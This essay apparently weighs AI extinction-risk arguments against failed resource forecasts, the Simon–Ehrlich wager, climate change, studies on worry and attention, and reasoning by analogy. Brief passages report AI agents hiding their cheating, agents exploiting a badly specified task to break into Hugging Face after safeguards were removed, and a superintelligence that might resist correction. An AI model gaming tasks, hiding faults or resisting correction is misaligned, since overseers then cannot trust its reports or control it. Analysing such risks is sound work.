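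In the scenario called business as usual, as Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, explains, growth stops because resources get harder to extract. Suppose an economy owns 100 machines, of which ten wear out every year. While the ore is rich, five machines can mine it, and the other 95 produce food, schooling and new machines. Once the rich ore has gone, mining takes 50. The other 50 still have to feed and school everyone and replace the ten that wear out. If they can't do all of that, the economy has fewer machines the next year, while the ore has become poorer still. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

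Decline in one part of the economy therefore causes decline elsewhere, and eventually the population falls. Delays make the fall steeper. Families take years to adjust how many children they have, and pollution may cause harm long after a factory releases it, so growth continues past the level the planet can support. The modellers call this *overshoot*.

Doubling the resources in World3 does not prevent a collapse, because industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. The modellers' main point was that solving one shortage pushes an expanding economy into another limit. Herrington tested four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the book:

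| Scenario | Assumptions | Result in the model | Variables it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from depletion | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industry | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

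Herrington compared ten variables in the model with real data, mostly up to between 2015 and 2020. For each one she calculated how far the model was from the real figure, and how far its recent trend was from the real trend:

value gap = (model − observed) / observed

trend gap = (model's change − observed change) / observed change

The changes cover the last five years of data. She accepted a gap of up to 20% in value and 50% in trend, and checked the average error over the whole period. The counts in the table add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count.

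Most of the values were close, which is impressive for a model whose makers had last calibrated it to data from around 1990. But the double-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so the data can't yet show whether a collapse or a moderate decline is coming. Herrington calls her findings inconclusive on that question.

The food results also count against Malthusian fears. In all four scenarios, food per person was 10–15% below the real figure. Their trend gaps ranged from −194% to −342%, and a gap below −100% means the modelled and real trends went in opposite directions.

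*The Limits to Growth* forecast that, without major changes, growth would end before 2100. Many critics unfairly dismissed it after 1990, claiming it had predicted that resources would run out by then. The part of its forecast about depletion has fared worst. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's authors, later admitted that non-renewable resources, especially fossil fuels, had turned out to be more plentiful than its business-as-usual scenario assumed. He came to expect that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would stop growth instead.

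### Why shortages bring their own remedies

The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected in the early 1970s that World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, contained no prices. In a real economy, a metal becomes more expensive as it becomes scarce, and people change what they do in response.

The economist Julian Simon described four ways people respond to a shortage, which Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy list in Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*: they use less of the material, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. When copper is expensive, for instance, plumbers fit plastic pipes, scrap dealers pay more for old wire, and mining companies dig ore that was previously unprofitable. Simon thought these efforts would eventually leave the price lower than before the shortage, so he called human inventiveness the ultimate resource.

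As copper becomes scarce, its price rises long before anyone mines the last tonne, and whoever finds more copper or a substitute makes money. That incentive exists even if nobody reads or believes a forecast. A forecaster who extrapolates from consumption and known reserves will therefore predict a shortage that people already have a financial reason to prevent.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on their disagreement. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. According to Marketplace (2025), Ehrlich would win if inflation-adjusted prices were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Simon would win if they were lower. The loser would pay the difference.

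The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the price of the basket of metals fell by 36% after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The sum is more than 36% of $1,000 because the two sides settled in 1990 dollars. By then, $1,000 in 1980 money was equivalent to nearly $1,600, and the metals were worth only about $1,000.

The result of the wager depended heavily on its dates, though people have cited it ever since as proof that resources are not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets. Simon's decade was one of the 15 worst for metal prices. Recessions, wars, cartels and speculators all move prices, so a single decade is weak evidence about scarcity. *Better lucky than good* (2022),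 which treats the bet as an investment, also finds that Ehrlich should usually have won if he had chosen his metals carefully.

Pooley and Tupy have replied in Simon's defence by dividing the price of the metals by a manual worker's hourly pay, which gives the time someone must work to buy them. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year bets. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended, and when they leave out war years, his share rises to 69.9%.

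These figures support Simon less than they appear to. Working time measures whether people can afford metals, and when wages rise they can afford more of almost everything, even if metals are getting scarcer. Leaving out war years, which for Pooley and Tupy include the War on Terror, also removes much of the 2000s, when metal prices rose steeply.

Comparing prices with output over a century gives better evidence for Simon. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports Hannah Ritchie's finding that the real prices of the five metals were not much different in 2022 than in 1900, with chromium perhaps an exception. Over the same period, annual copper production rose 40-fold and nickel production 250-fold. If these metals had been close to running out, their prices should have risen. The end date matters, though. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, calculates that Simon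 would have won the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, that 15 trends would get worse over ten years. These included global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, the area of tropical forest and the number of species. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people lived, not on the conditions around them. He compared the offer to betting on the state of the running track instead of on the athletes. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak find in *Care to Wager Again?* that the result over the first decade would have favoured Ehrlich and Schneider.

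The two bets suggest that Simon's mechanism stops working for pollution. Mining companies sell copper, so a shortage raises its price. But nobody owns the atmosphere, and a power station that fills it with carbon dioxide usually pays little or nothing for the damage. Herrington makes a related objection to Solow's expectation that the public would demand higher taxes on scarce resources, noting that governments have kept subsidising fossil fuels. Her point explains why pollution could keep getting worse while metals stayed cheap, though it doesn't make the forecasts of depletion right.

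### Whether anything similar corrects AI

The sceptics have a strong case if AI risk is like a copper shortage, because people will deal with the danger without being persuaded to, but the failed forecasts of depletion are much less reassuring if AI risk is more like carbon dioxide emissions.

Some pressures on AI companies work like prices. A company whose system deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer and may have to pay damages. Insurers can refuse to cover a dangerous product, and regulators can ban it. These pressures don't require anyone to have an opinion about extinction, and companies that respond by fixing ordinary faults may also remove the causes of much worse ones.

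Small failures can also be informative. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks these may reveal something about the larger risks. The economist Noah Smith goes further in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Shapira, arguing that incidents of rogue AI lower p(doom), although his own estimate had just risen tenfold, according to the title.

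One opposing argument is that no one can learn from an extinction. Two critics of p(doom) figures concede in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Lawsuits and lost customers are also poor deterrents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A firm valued at a trillion dollars would lose the same trillion whether its product destroyed a city or killed everyone, so most of the harm from an extinction would fall on other people, as the harm from carbon dioxide emissions does.

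These pressures also act only on faults that people notice, and OpenAI's agents had learned to hide their cheating. Pressure to remove visible faults might therefore produce systems that hide them better. Buyers notice a copper shortage and can look for substitutes without resistance, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might well resist attempts to correct it. Simon trusted human inventiveness to overcome any shortage, but the people who fear superintelligence are worried about something more inventive than humans.

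People have sometimes checked in advance whether an action could cause an irreversible disaster. In 1942, scientists working towards the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. Checking in advance is the right way to treat a danger that allows no second attempt. But Bethe could rely on known physics, and there is no equivalent for superintelligence.

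The disagreement is largely about whether serious but survivable accidents will come before a fatal one, and whether they will resemble it closely enough for people to learn how to avoid it. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that such accidents do come first. But if AI systems reached superintelligence very quickly, there might be few more accidents to learn from.

### Sceptics who still see serious risks

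The two writers in Breakthrough Journal examine p(doom) as they have long examined environmental alarms, by asking exactly how a catastrophe would happen and which assumptions produced its estimated probability. They acknowledge that they have no special knowledge of AI. They expect the remedies for a new risk to be more readily available and less sweeping than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics believe.

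When they apply this to AI, they find powerful tools that governments or criminals could use to do terrible damage, but little evidence of systems acting of their own volition. They think talk of extinction distracts from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. They point out that a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

The record of environmental forecasts made the writers suspicious of AI warnings, but their argument doesn't really depend on it. Their conclusion rests on examining the routes to catastrophe, which someone who knew nothing of those forecasts could do equally well. The argument is therefore only as strong as that examination, which varies in quality. For example, they note that RAND thought AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly manufacturing extremely potent greenhouse gases, and they ask why an AI capable of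 that couldn't also make more warheads. That is a good question, but such an AI may be able to, in which case RAND was too quick to rule out extinction by nuclear war.

They also compare the alarming incidents of 2026 to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something breaks. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its standard safeguards, and the incident showed which ones commercial models need. This reasonably explains why the agents misbehaved, but it is less reassuring about containment, since failed test flights don't usually harm outsiders and the agents broke into a real company.

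GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reaches a similar position from the history of panics about technology, such as that of the scribes who destroyed early printing presses because they feared for their jobs. It dismisses extinction but takes cyberattacks and bioweapons seriously. It also criticizes Coxon as vague for mentioning only a new virus or attacks on infrastructure when someone asked him how AI would kill everyone. The usual reply, which Russell's remark about the chimpanzees illustrates, is that the less intelligent side can't be expected to name the method. This reply has some merit, but it would excuse any amount of vagueness.

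The writer in The American Conservative is less certain. His list of failed predictions includes none about resources, and he begins by treating AI as another item on it. He concludes, however, that a long run of failed predictions does not justify dismissing this one, because too many people who know more than he does are very worried. He asks them to be much more specific about what they fear, since few people now trust scientists enough to take their word for it.

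His list also has a weakness he doesn't mention. The teachers who made him hide under a desk were preparing for a war that might happen. That it didn't happen doesn't show they were wrong about the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the people who said to stop were wrong.

### What the record of failure leaves out

Hardly any of the famous resource forecasts predicted extinction. Malthus expected recurring famine, Jevons expected Britain to decline, and Hubbert forecast only a fall in oil production. Even the worst scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* leave billions of people alive. The failure of these forecasts is evidence about how well people predict shortages, and anyone using it against AI warnings has to explain why the two kinds of prediction should fail for the same reason. Nobody argues for AI extinction by projecting the consumption of a finite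 stock. If AI forecasts did use the same reasoning as resource forecasts, a sceptic could fairly argue that forecasters who were wrong about famine, a far more common event than extinction, deserve even less trust about extinction.

Another reply is that nobody can survive to see a forecast of human extinction come true, so anyone who checks the record will find that all such forecasts have failed. Imagine 1,000 safe worlds, where the chance of extinction is 1% per decade, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 50%. After five decades, people would remain on about 951 of the safe worlds and 31 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all 982 would find that no prediction of extinction had come true.

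This shows that a perfect record of failed extinction forecasts is compatible with great danger, but not that survival is worthless as evidence. In the example, about 97% of the surviving worlds are safe, so a survivor who knew nothing else would have some reason to think hers was safe. Some philosophers reject this inference, because no one could have found herself in a world without people. But even if the inference is sound, survival so far is evidence about the dangers of past decades, none of which contained a superintelligence.

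The survivor effect also doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast that England would not exist in 2000, since many people were alive that year to see that it did. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method can test forecasts of famines, metal prices and national collapse, and fails only for forecasts that everyone will die.

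Finally, some warnings look like failures because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to end it almost entirely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. It would be a mistake to count this warning as a false alarm, since it helped bring about the cuts that limited the damage.

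A predicted disaster may fail to happen because the warning was wrong or because people acted on it, and it is usually possible to tell which by checking whether they removed the cause. Manufacturers stopped making almost all CFCs, which were depleting the ozone layer. Ehrlich predicted that population growth would cause famines, but the population more than doubled after 1968, from about 3.5 billion to over 8 billion, without the famines he had forecast, so his warning was wrong. The ozone layer also had no market price that could rise and lead people to conserve it. It recovered because governments believed the chemists' warning and acted before the worst of the harm, which they would not have done if they had discounted it because Malthus had been wrong.

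Believing a false warning can also do great harm. When a leading scientific journal paid tribute to Ehrlich as a "visionary", Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that he had advocated pressing India to sterilise men with several children, with the help of American helicopters and surgical instruments. Supporters of such measures could argue that hundreds of millions of lives were at stake. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed far milder measures, which were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and to slow development. These would cost money and delay some benefits if the fear proved groundless.

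## The case for putting climate change first because its harm has begun

Most of the famines Ehrlich predicted never came, but warming is already doing harm. Some people think this is enough to put climate change ahead of AI. Leah Stokes, an environmental policy professor, argued in a September 2026 essay that climate change is the more concrete threat because it already kills people, while the danger from AI is hypothetical. Her examples, as reported by Harlan, were the deadly heatwaves in Europe that summer and an ice collapse in Nepal in August. She also complained that AI was taking up all our attention and that many people had conveniently forgotten how urgent climate change is.

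Stokes claims that a threat that already has victims should rank above one that has none, and that concern about AI detracts from efforts to address climate change. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

### Versions of the argument from 2023 and 2026

On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar and colleagues objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. They also favoured starting with present harms because people who won't do the hard work on current problems have no reason to be confident that they could handle future ones. This argument applies better to AI's present harms than to climate change, since cutting emissions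 doesn't teach people how to control software, although it might give governments practice in cooperating.

In the summer of 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accepted that a superintelligence could in principle wipe out humanity, but thought it very unlikely. They objected to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study everything. They pointed out that an asteroid strike could also end humanity, and that societies spend little on preventing one because the money would come from more pressing problems such as climate change.

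They also thought people could afford to wait. An AI system depends on humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so it would have no reason to get rid of them until someone had automated all of this. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene. (One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so this view has support inside the AI industry as well as among its critics.)

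The checkpoints help only if somebody acts on them. Climate scientists have measured rising carbon dioxide since 1958, which gave governments a very clear series of checkpoints, and governments failed to act on most of them. People who think governments have neglected the climate shouldn't be too confident that those governments would respond promptly to warning signs from AI.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, go further and call any rational p(doom) "minuscule". They dispute the expectation that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and others predict in a recent paper that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that progress will then accelerate dramatically. Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that progress could stall for lack of better chips, data, training environments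 or some discovery about how minds work. They add that nobody has a precise plan for building artificial general intelligence, and ask why machines would know how to make a machine more intelligent than people if people don't.

These are good reasons to doubt the 2028 date, but they don't make the probability minuscule. Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves call the claim that AI is on the verge of general intelligence "highly uncertain", which is different from nearly impossible. To rule it out, they would have to show that one of the bottlenecks will probably hold for a long time. Their last question has a partial answer. The programmers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have beaten him themselves, but they wrote a procedure that learned to play better than they did. This shows that people can build a system with an ability they lack,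 though Go is a narrow task, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is near.

Hattiangadi and colleagues are more convincing about the attack on Hugging Face. They deny that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", because the models lack human intentions and were exploiting a badly specified task, which even a robot vacuum cleaner can do. They hold OpenAI entirely responsible because it removed many safeguards, trained its models to be persistent, and left them running for weeks without adequate supervision. That seems right about blame, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a company that was careless with these systems may be careless with more capable ones.

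### Deaths and losses from warming

The Lancet Countdown, an international research project on climate and health, estimated in its 2025 report that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Heat also killed people before the planet warmed, so only part of that total is due to climate change. *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (Vicedo-Cabrera et al., 2021) studied 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37% of their summer heat deaths to human-caused warming. If the same share held worldwide, warming would account for roughly 200,000 of the 546,000 annual deaths.

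This figure is rough because the two studies cover different places and years. It leaves out deaths from floods, failed harvests and the spread of disease, though milder winters also save some people who would have died of cold. Even without an exact total, Stokes is right that climate change is already doing harm.

Financial losses are harder to attribute to warming. The reinsurance company Munich Re estimated that natural disasters caused about $320 billion in damage in 2024, most of it from storms, floods and other weather. Some of those storms would have struck without warming, and losses also grow when people build more expensive houses on exposed coasts. Warming's share is therefore smaller than the total, though probably still large.

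A United Nations report cited by Hattiangadi and colleagues projects up to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, slightly above the 2.6°C that Harlan gives. Katherine Richardson, a Copenhagen scientist who studies the planet's limits, told Harlan that nobody knows for certain whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer, because nearly all of human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures. Bill Gates, who has funded climate projects for years, argued in 2025 that climate change would not wipe out humanity and that people would still be able to live and thrive in most of the world.

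### How much AI's electricity use adds

In 2023 Richards and colleagues called AI's emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole, and doubted that AI would ever be a major emitter. Three years later, Hattiangadi and colleagues made energy use central to their case. They say that AI's demand will reach 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, that fossil fuels will supply most of the increase, and that the race to build AI could therefore hasten a climate tipping point.

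The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030. According to Harlan, the IEA has since found that electricity use by AI data centres rose 50% in one year. He also cites a United Nations University institute, which expects these centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh combined, which together have about 650 million people.

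But the 3% figure probably overstates AI's share of energy. It closely matches the IEA's projection for 2030, which is a share of electricity and covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume, so 3% of electricity is about 0.6% of energy. The IEA expected data centres to produce less than 1.5% of energy-related emissions up to 2035, even if AI grew faster than in its main forecast.

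The agency also expected renewables to meet about half of the growth in demand. But a wind farm that powers a data centre isn't available to replace a coal plant. Google planned in 2020 to run on carbon-free energy by 2030, and Microsoft planned to be removing more carbon than it emitted by then. Harlan reports that both companies' emissions are still rising.

The race to build AI makes warming worse, but much less than cars, heating and heavy industry do. Hattiangadi and colleagues want emissions to fall by 18% before the end of the decade, and closing every data centre would achieve only a small part of that. AI may also slightly reduce the harm from warming. Engineers already use it to plan coastal protection in the Maldives, and it could improve disaster warnings.

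### What present harm can show

Deaths from a threat show that it is real, but they don't show that it is larger than a threat that has killed no one, particularly if the question is which could end humanity. The World Health Organization estimates that falls kill about 684,000 people a year, more than the Lancet Countdown's figure for heat, and nobody thinks falls could end humanity. Nuclear weapons have killed no one in war since 1945, yet few people would consider them a smaller threat than falls.

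Stokes's rule would also have worked against the early climate movement. In 1979, Charney's panel was warning about harm decades away, while smog and polluted rivers were already making people ill. A politician who insisted on dealing with visible harms first would have had a respectable reason to ignore warming, and the delay would have made the harm from warming worse.

The word "hypothetical" makes the argument look better than it is, because it can mean either that something hasn't happened yet or that it is unlikely to happen. For example, heavy smokers who feel well still have a real risk of cancer. The same confusion appears in a Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how societies assess risks, uses that editorial as one of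 its main examples. A future danger can be as real as a present one, and the two sides disagree about whether AI extinction is a real future danger.

AI has victims too, if its use as a weapon counts. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) opens with a Russian drone attack in July on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, in which an onboard chip chose the final target and three civilians died. The main example in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* is Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. These cases, like deaths in heatwaves, are weak evidence about extinction. In both, an army was using AI as a weapon and had not lost control of a superintelligence.

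Ord ranks AI above climate change only among things that might end humanity. Harlan goes further and writes that the damage from warming matters only as long as civilisation survives, which is too strong. A family that loses its home in a flood has suffered that loss whatever happens to humanity in 2050, and a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would be among the worst events in history even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Anyone who cares about extinction because of the people who would die has the same reason to care about those deaths.

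How these harms compare depends mostly on the probability of extinction. If warming kills 200,000 people a year through heat, it will kill two million in a decade. A one-in-4,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people in that decade gives the same number of expected deaths. Counting other deaths from warming would raise this break-even probability, as would giving less weight to speculative estimates, but it would probably still be far below the figures that Hubinger and others have given. Hattiangadi and colleagues therefore need p(doom) to be minuscule, not merely low. Bhattacharya and Bera's position is more awkward, because they consider the 10–25% estimates unscientific but say that such high odds should be taken seriously, and they still tell readers in their headline to fear climate change more.

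A separate argument for putting climate change first is that its remedies already exist. It would hold even if warming had not yet killed anyone.

### Whether people have a limited supply of worry

Stokes's complaint about attention is easier to test. It rests on what psychologists call the *finite pool of worry*, the idea that concern about one threat leaves people with less concern for others. If this is true, alarming headlines about superintelligence make people a little less worried about the climate.

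The best evidence in favour comes from the recession that began in 2008. The psychologists Lorraine Whitmarsh and Elke Weber found separately that economic worries displaced concern about climate change. Whitmarsh found that this showed up as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious, not just as people saying they had other things on their minds.

COVID-19 was a much harsher test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) repeated an April 2019 survey of British residents with 1,858 of the same people in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. This is better than drawing a new sample, because any change must come from people changing their answers.

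Very little had changed. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not differ significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, although the two were almost level when the question was about Britain.

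People were about as worried about climate change as before the pandemic, but they mentioned it less than half as often. Evensen and colleagues also searched about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

The hypothesis could still be true despite this finding, because school strikes and the Australian bushfires took place between the two surveys and could have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 article on young people's mental health and sleep, cites other research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts and the pandemic, and calls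 the overall evidence mixed.

The British result suggests that alarm about superintelligence is unlikely to stop people from believing in climate change or caring about it, since even a pandemic that confined them to their homes hardly did. But that alarm may well make them talk about climate change less. Stokes could be right that AI has taken over the conversation, even if her readers are as worried about warming as ever.

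### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the closely related claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Critics of the 2023 statement had often made this claim, usually without evidence. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and half of those in the second were British.

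One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

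On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of the immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 increase was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests.

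One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Its participants also thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, even just after reading about extinction.

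This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from it that the claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. People could also give every concern a high rating, so the ratings couldn't reveal a limit that appears only when people have to choose. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

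The experiments don't settle Stokes's own complaint. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other issues in society were, but the article doesn't report their answers, so it doesn't show whether reading about AI extinction makes people care less about the climate. Hoes and Gilardi also surveyed ordinary people, while Stokes and other climate advocates are at least as concerned about what governments do.

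### Attention from politicians and the press

Politicians' time is limited, even if people's capacity for worry may not be, so an hour of a summit spent on AI can't also be spent on emissions. Harlan describes climate activists as competing for a small amount of political attention, and notes that when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, people expected him and President Trump to discuss AI safety but not climate change. This is weak evidence that AI displaced climate change, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and would be unlikely to have raised it even if AI did not exist.

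Climate's lower profile has other possible explanations. Kamenetz, in *The most important thing we're not talking about*, agrees that the issue has slipped into the background, but lists AI alongside war in Iran, an economic shock and the Epstein files. The New Republic's *Life in a Warming World* reports that many politicians have dropped the climate agenda, and regards this as what Trump's team had promised all along. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing how much time legislators gave to climate before and after the panic of September 2026, preferably in countries where climate policy had not just changed for other reasons.

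The evidence is mixed on whether concern about extinction draws policymakers' attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of publicity about extinction but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects connected to catastrophe.

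Until recently, talk of extinction may have held too little attention to draw much away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about existential risk had failed to mobilise the public for long, whereas concern about AI rose when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. Interest has grown since then. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though thinking so is much weaker than ranking the threat above the cost of living or the climate.

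People who fear AI make the same complaint in reverse. The Spectator Australia's writer says the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia got a few paragraphs in a few places, while by his "unscientific count" the media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans. He and Stokes each believe that the threat that worries the other gets the coverage their own deserves, and neither offers a systematic count.

Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister due to preside over the United Nations climate conference in November 2026, said that its agenda would include AI's growing use of energy. Some remedies for climate change and AI risk also overlap. Building data centres more slowly would reduce the emissions that concern Hattiangadi and colleagues. It would probably also delay superintelligence, although they don't expect anyone to build it.

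## The case for judging AI risk without a comparison class

People who compare AI with global warming, or with the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted, are using a past case to decide how seriously to take a new one. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop doing this. He thinks people in this debate often treat analogies as arguments, and that the analogies suggest a specific, credible model of AI where none exists.

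### Barnett's complaint

Barnett's examples come from prominent people. Hinton has likened AI to nuclear weapons, because everyone would lose. Russell has said that building it is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, repeated a comparison with raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever, which he suspects would have undermined her argument. People raise both animals, and he sees nothing about AI that makes the chimpanzee a better match.

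Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is possible, since a carefully raised chimpanzee can still become a dangerous adult. But he wants detailed arguments about how AI systems work before concluding that misalignment is likely. He adds that people who fear AI are already strict with analogies they dislike, such as the one between AI and Google Maps, and could be equally strict with their own.

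The complaint applies a little differently to climate change and resource depletion. The chimpanzee stands in for the AI system, whereas Charney and Ehrlich stand in for the people giving the warnings, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for a model of how AI behaves. But people choose these cases, and the nuclear comparisons, just as selectively. CISAC preferred nuclear winter to nuclear war in a commentary that was mainly about disinformation, polarisation and other harms that spread through society, which nuclear winter suits better. A writer who feared a sudden takeover would probably have kept the comparison to nuclear war.

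Barnett's critics asked what people should use instead. Nobody can examine a superintelligence, so anyone who gives up analogies has to rely on untested theory. Barnett sketched a future in which companies train AI systems on human data to do human jobs, and the systems gradually become part of society. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that calling it straightforward hid a choice about which trends will continue, and that an explicit analogy at least makes its assumptions visible. Another said the sketch was reassuring only because it made readers think of children growing up. Barnett answered that he had meant it as a picture, not an argument, and added a note saying so, but he still hadn't supplied the detailed model he wanted from others.

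Sometimes an analogy is the only evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes odd markings on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Modern Peruvian potters mark their pots so that they can find them in a shared kiln, and archaeologists inferred that the Moche had done the same. The archaeologists couldn't ask the Moche, but they had the pots and knew how potters share a kiln, which is much more evidence than people have when they reason about superintelligence.

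### What makes an analogy good evidence

Counting similarities can give the wrong answer, because some similarities weaken an inference. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet early Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold makes life harder.

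The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that, in an argument by analogy, the similarities between the two cases must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's looser version, from 2010, requires a clear connection of some kind in the familiar case and reason to think it could hold in the new one.

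The discovery that meperidine relieves pain illustrates the test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was studying the compound, which has a structure like morphine's, when he saw that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine had done before. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and trials proved him right. The analogy was good because a drug's structure largely determines its effects in the body, and he knew of no difference between the compounds that would stop meperidine from relieving pain.

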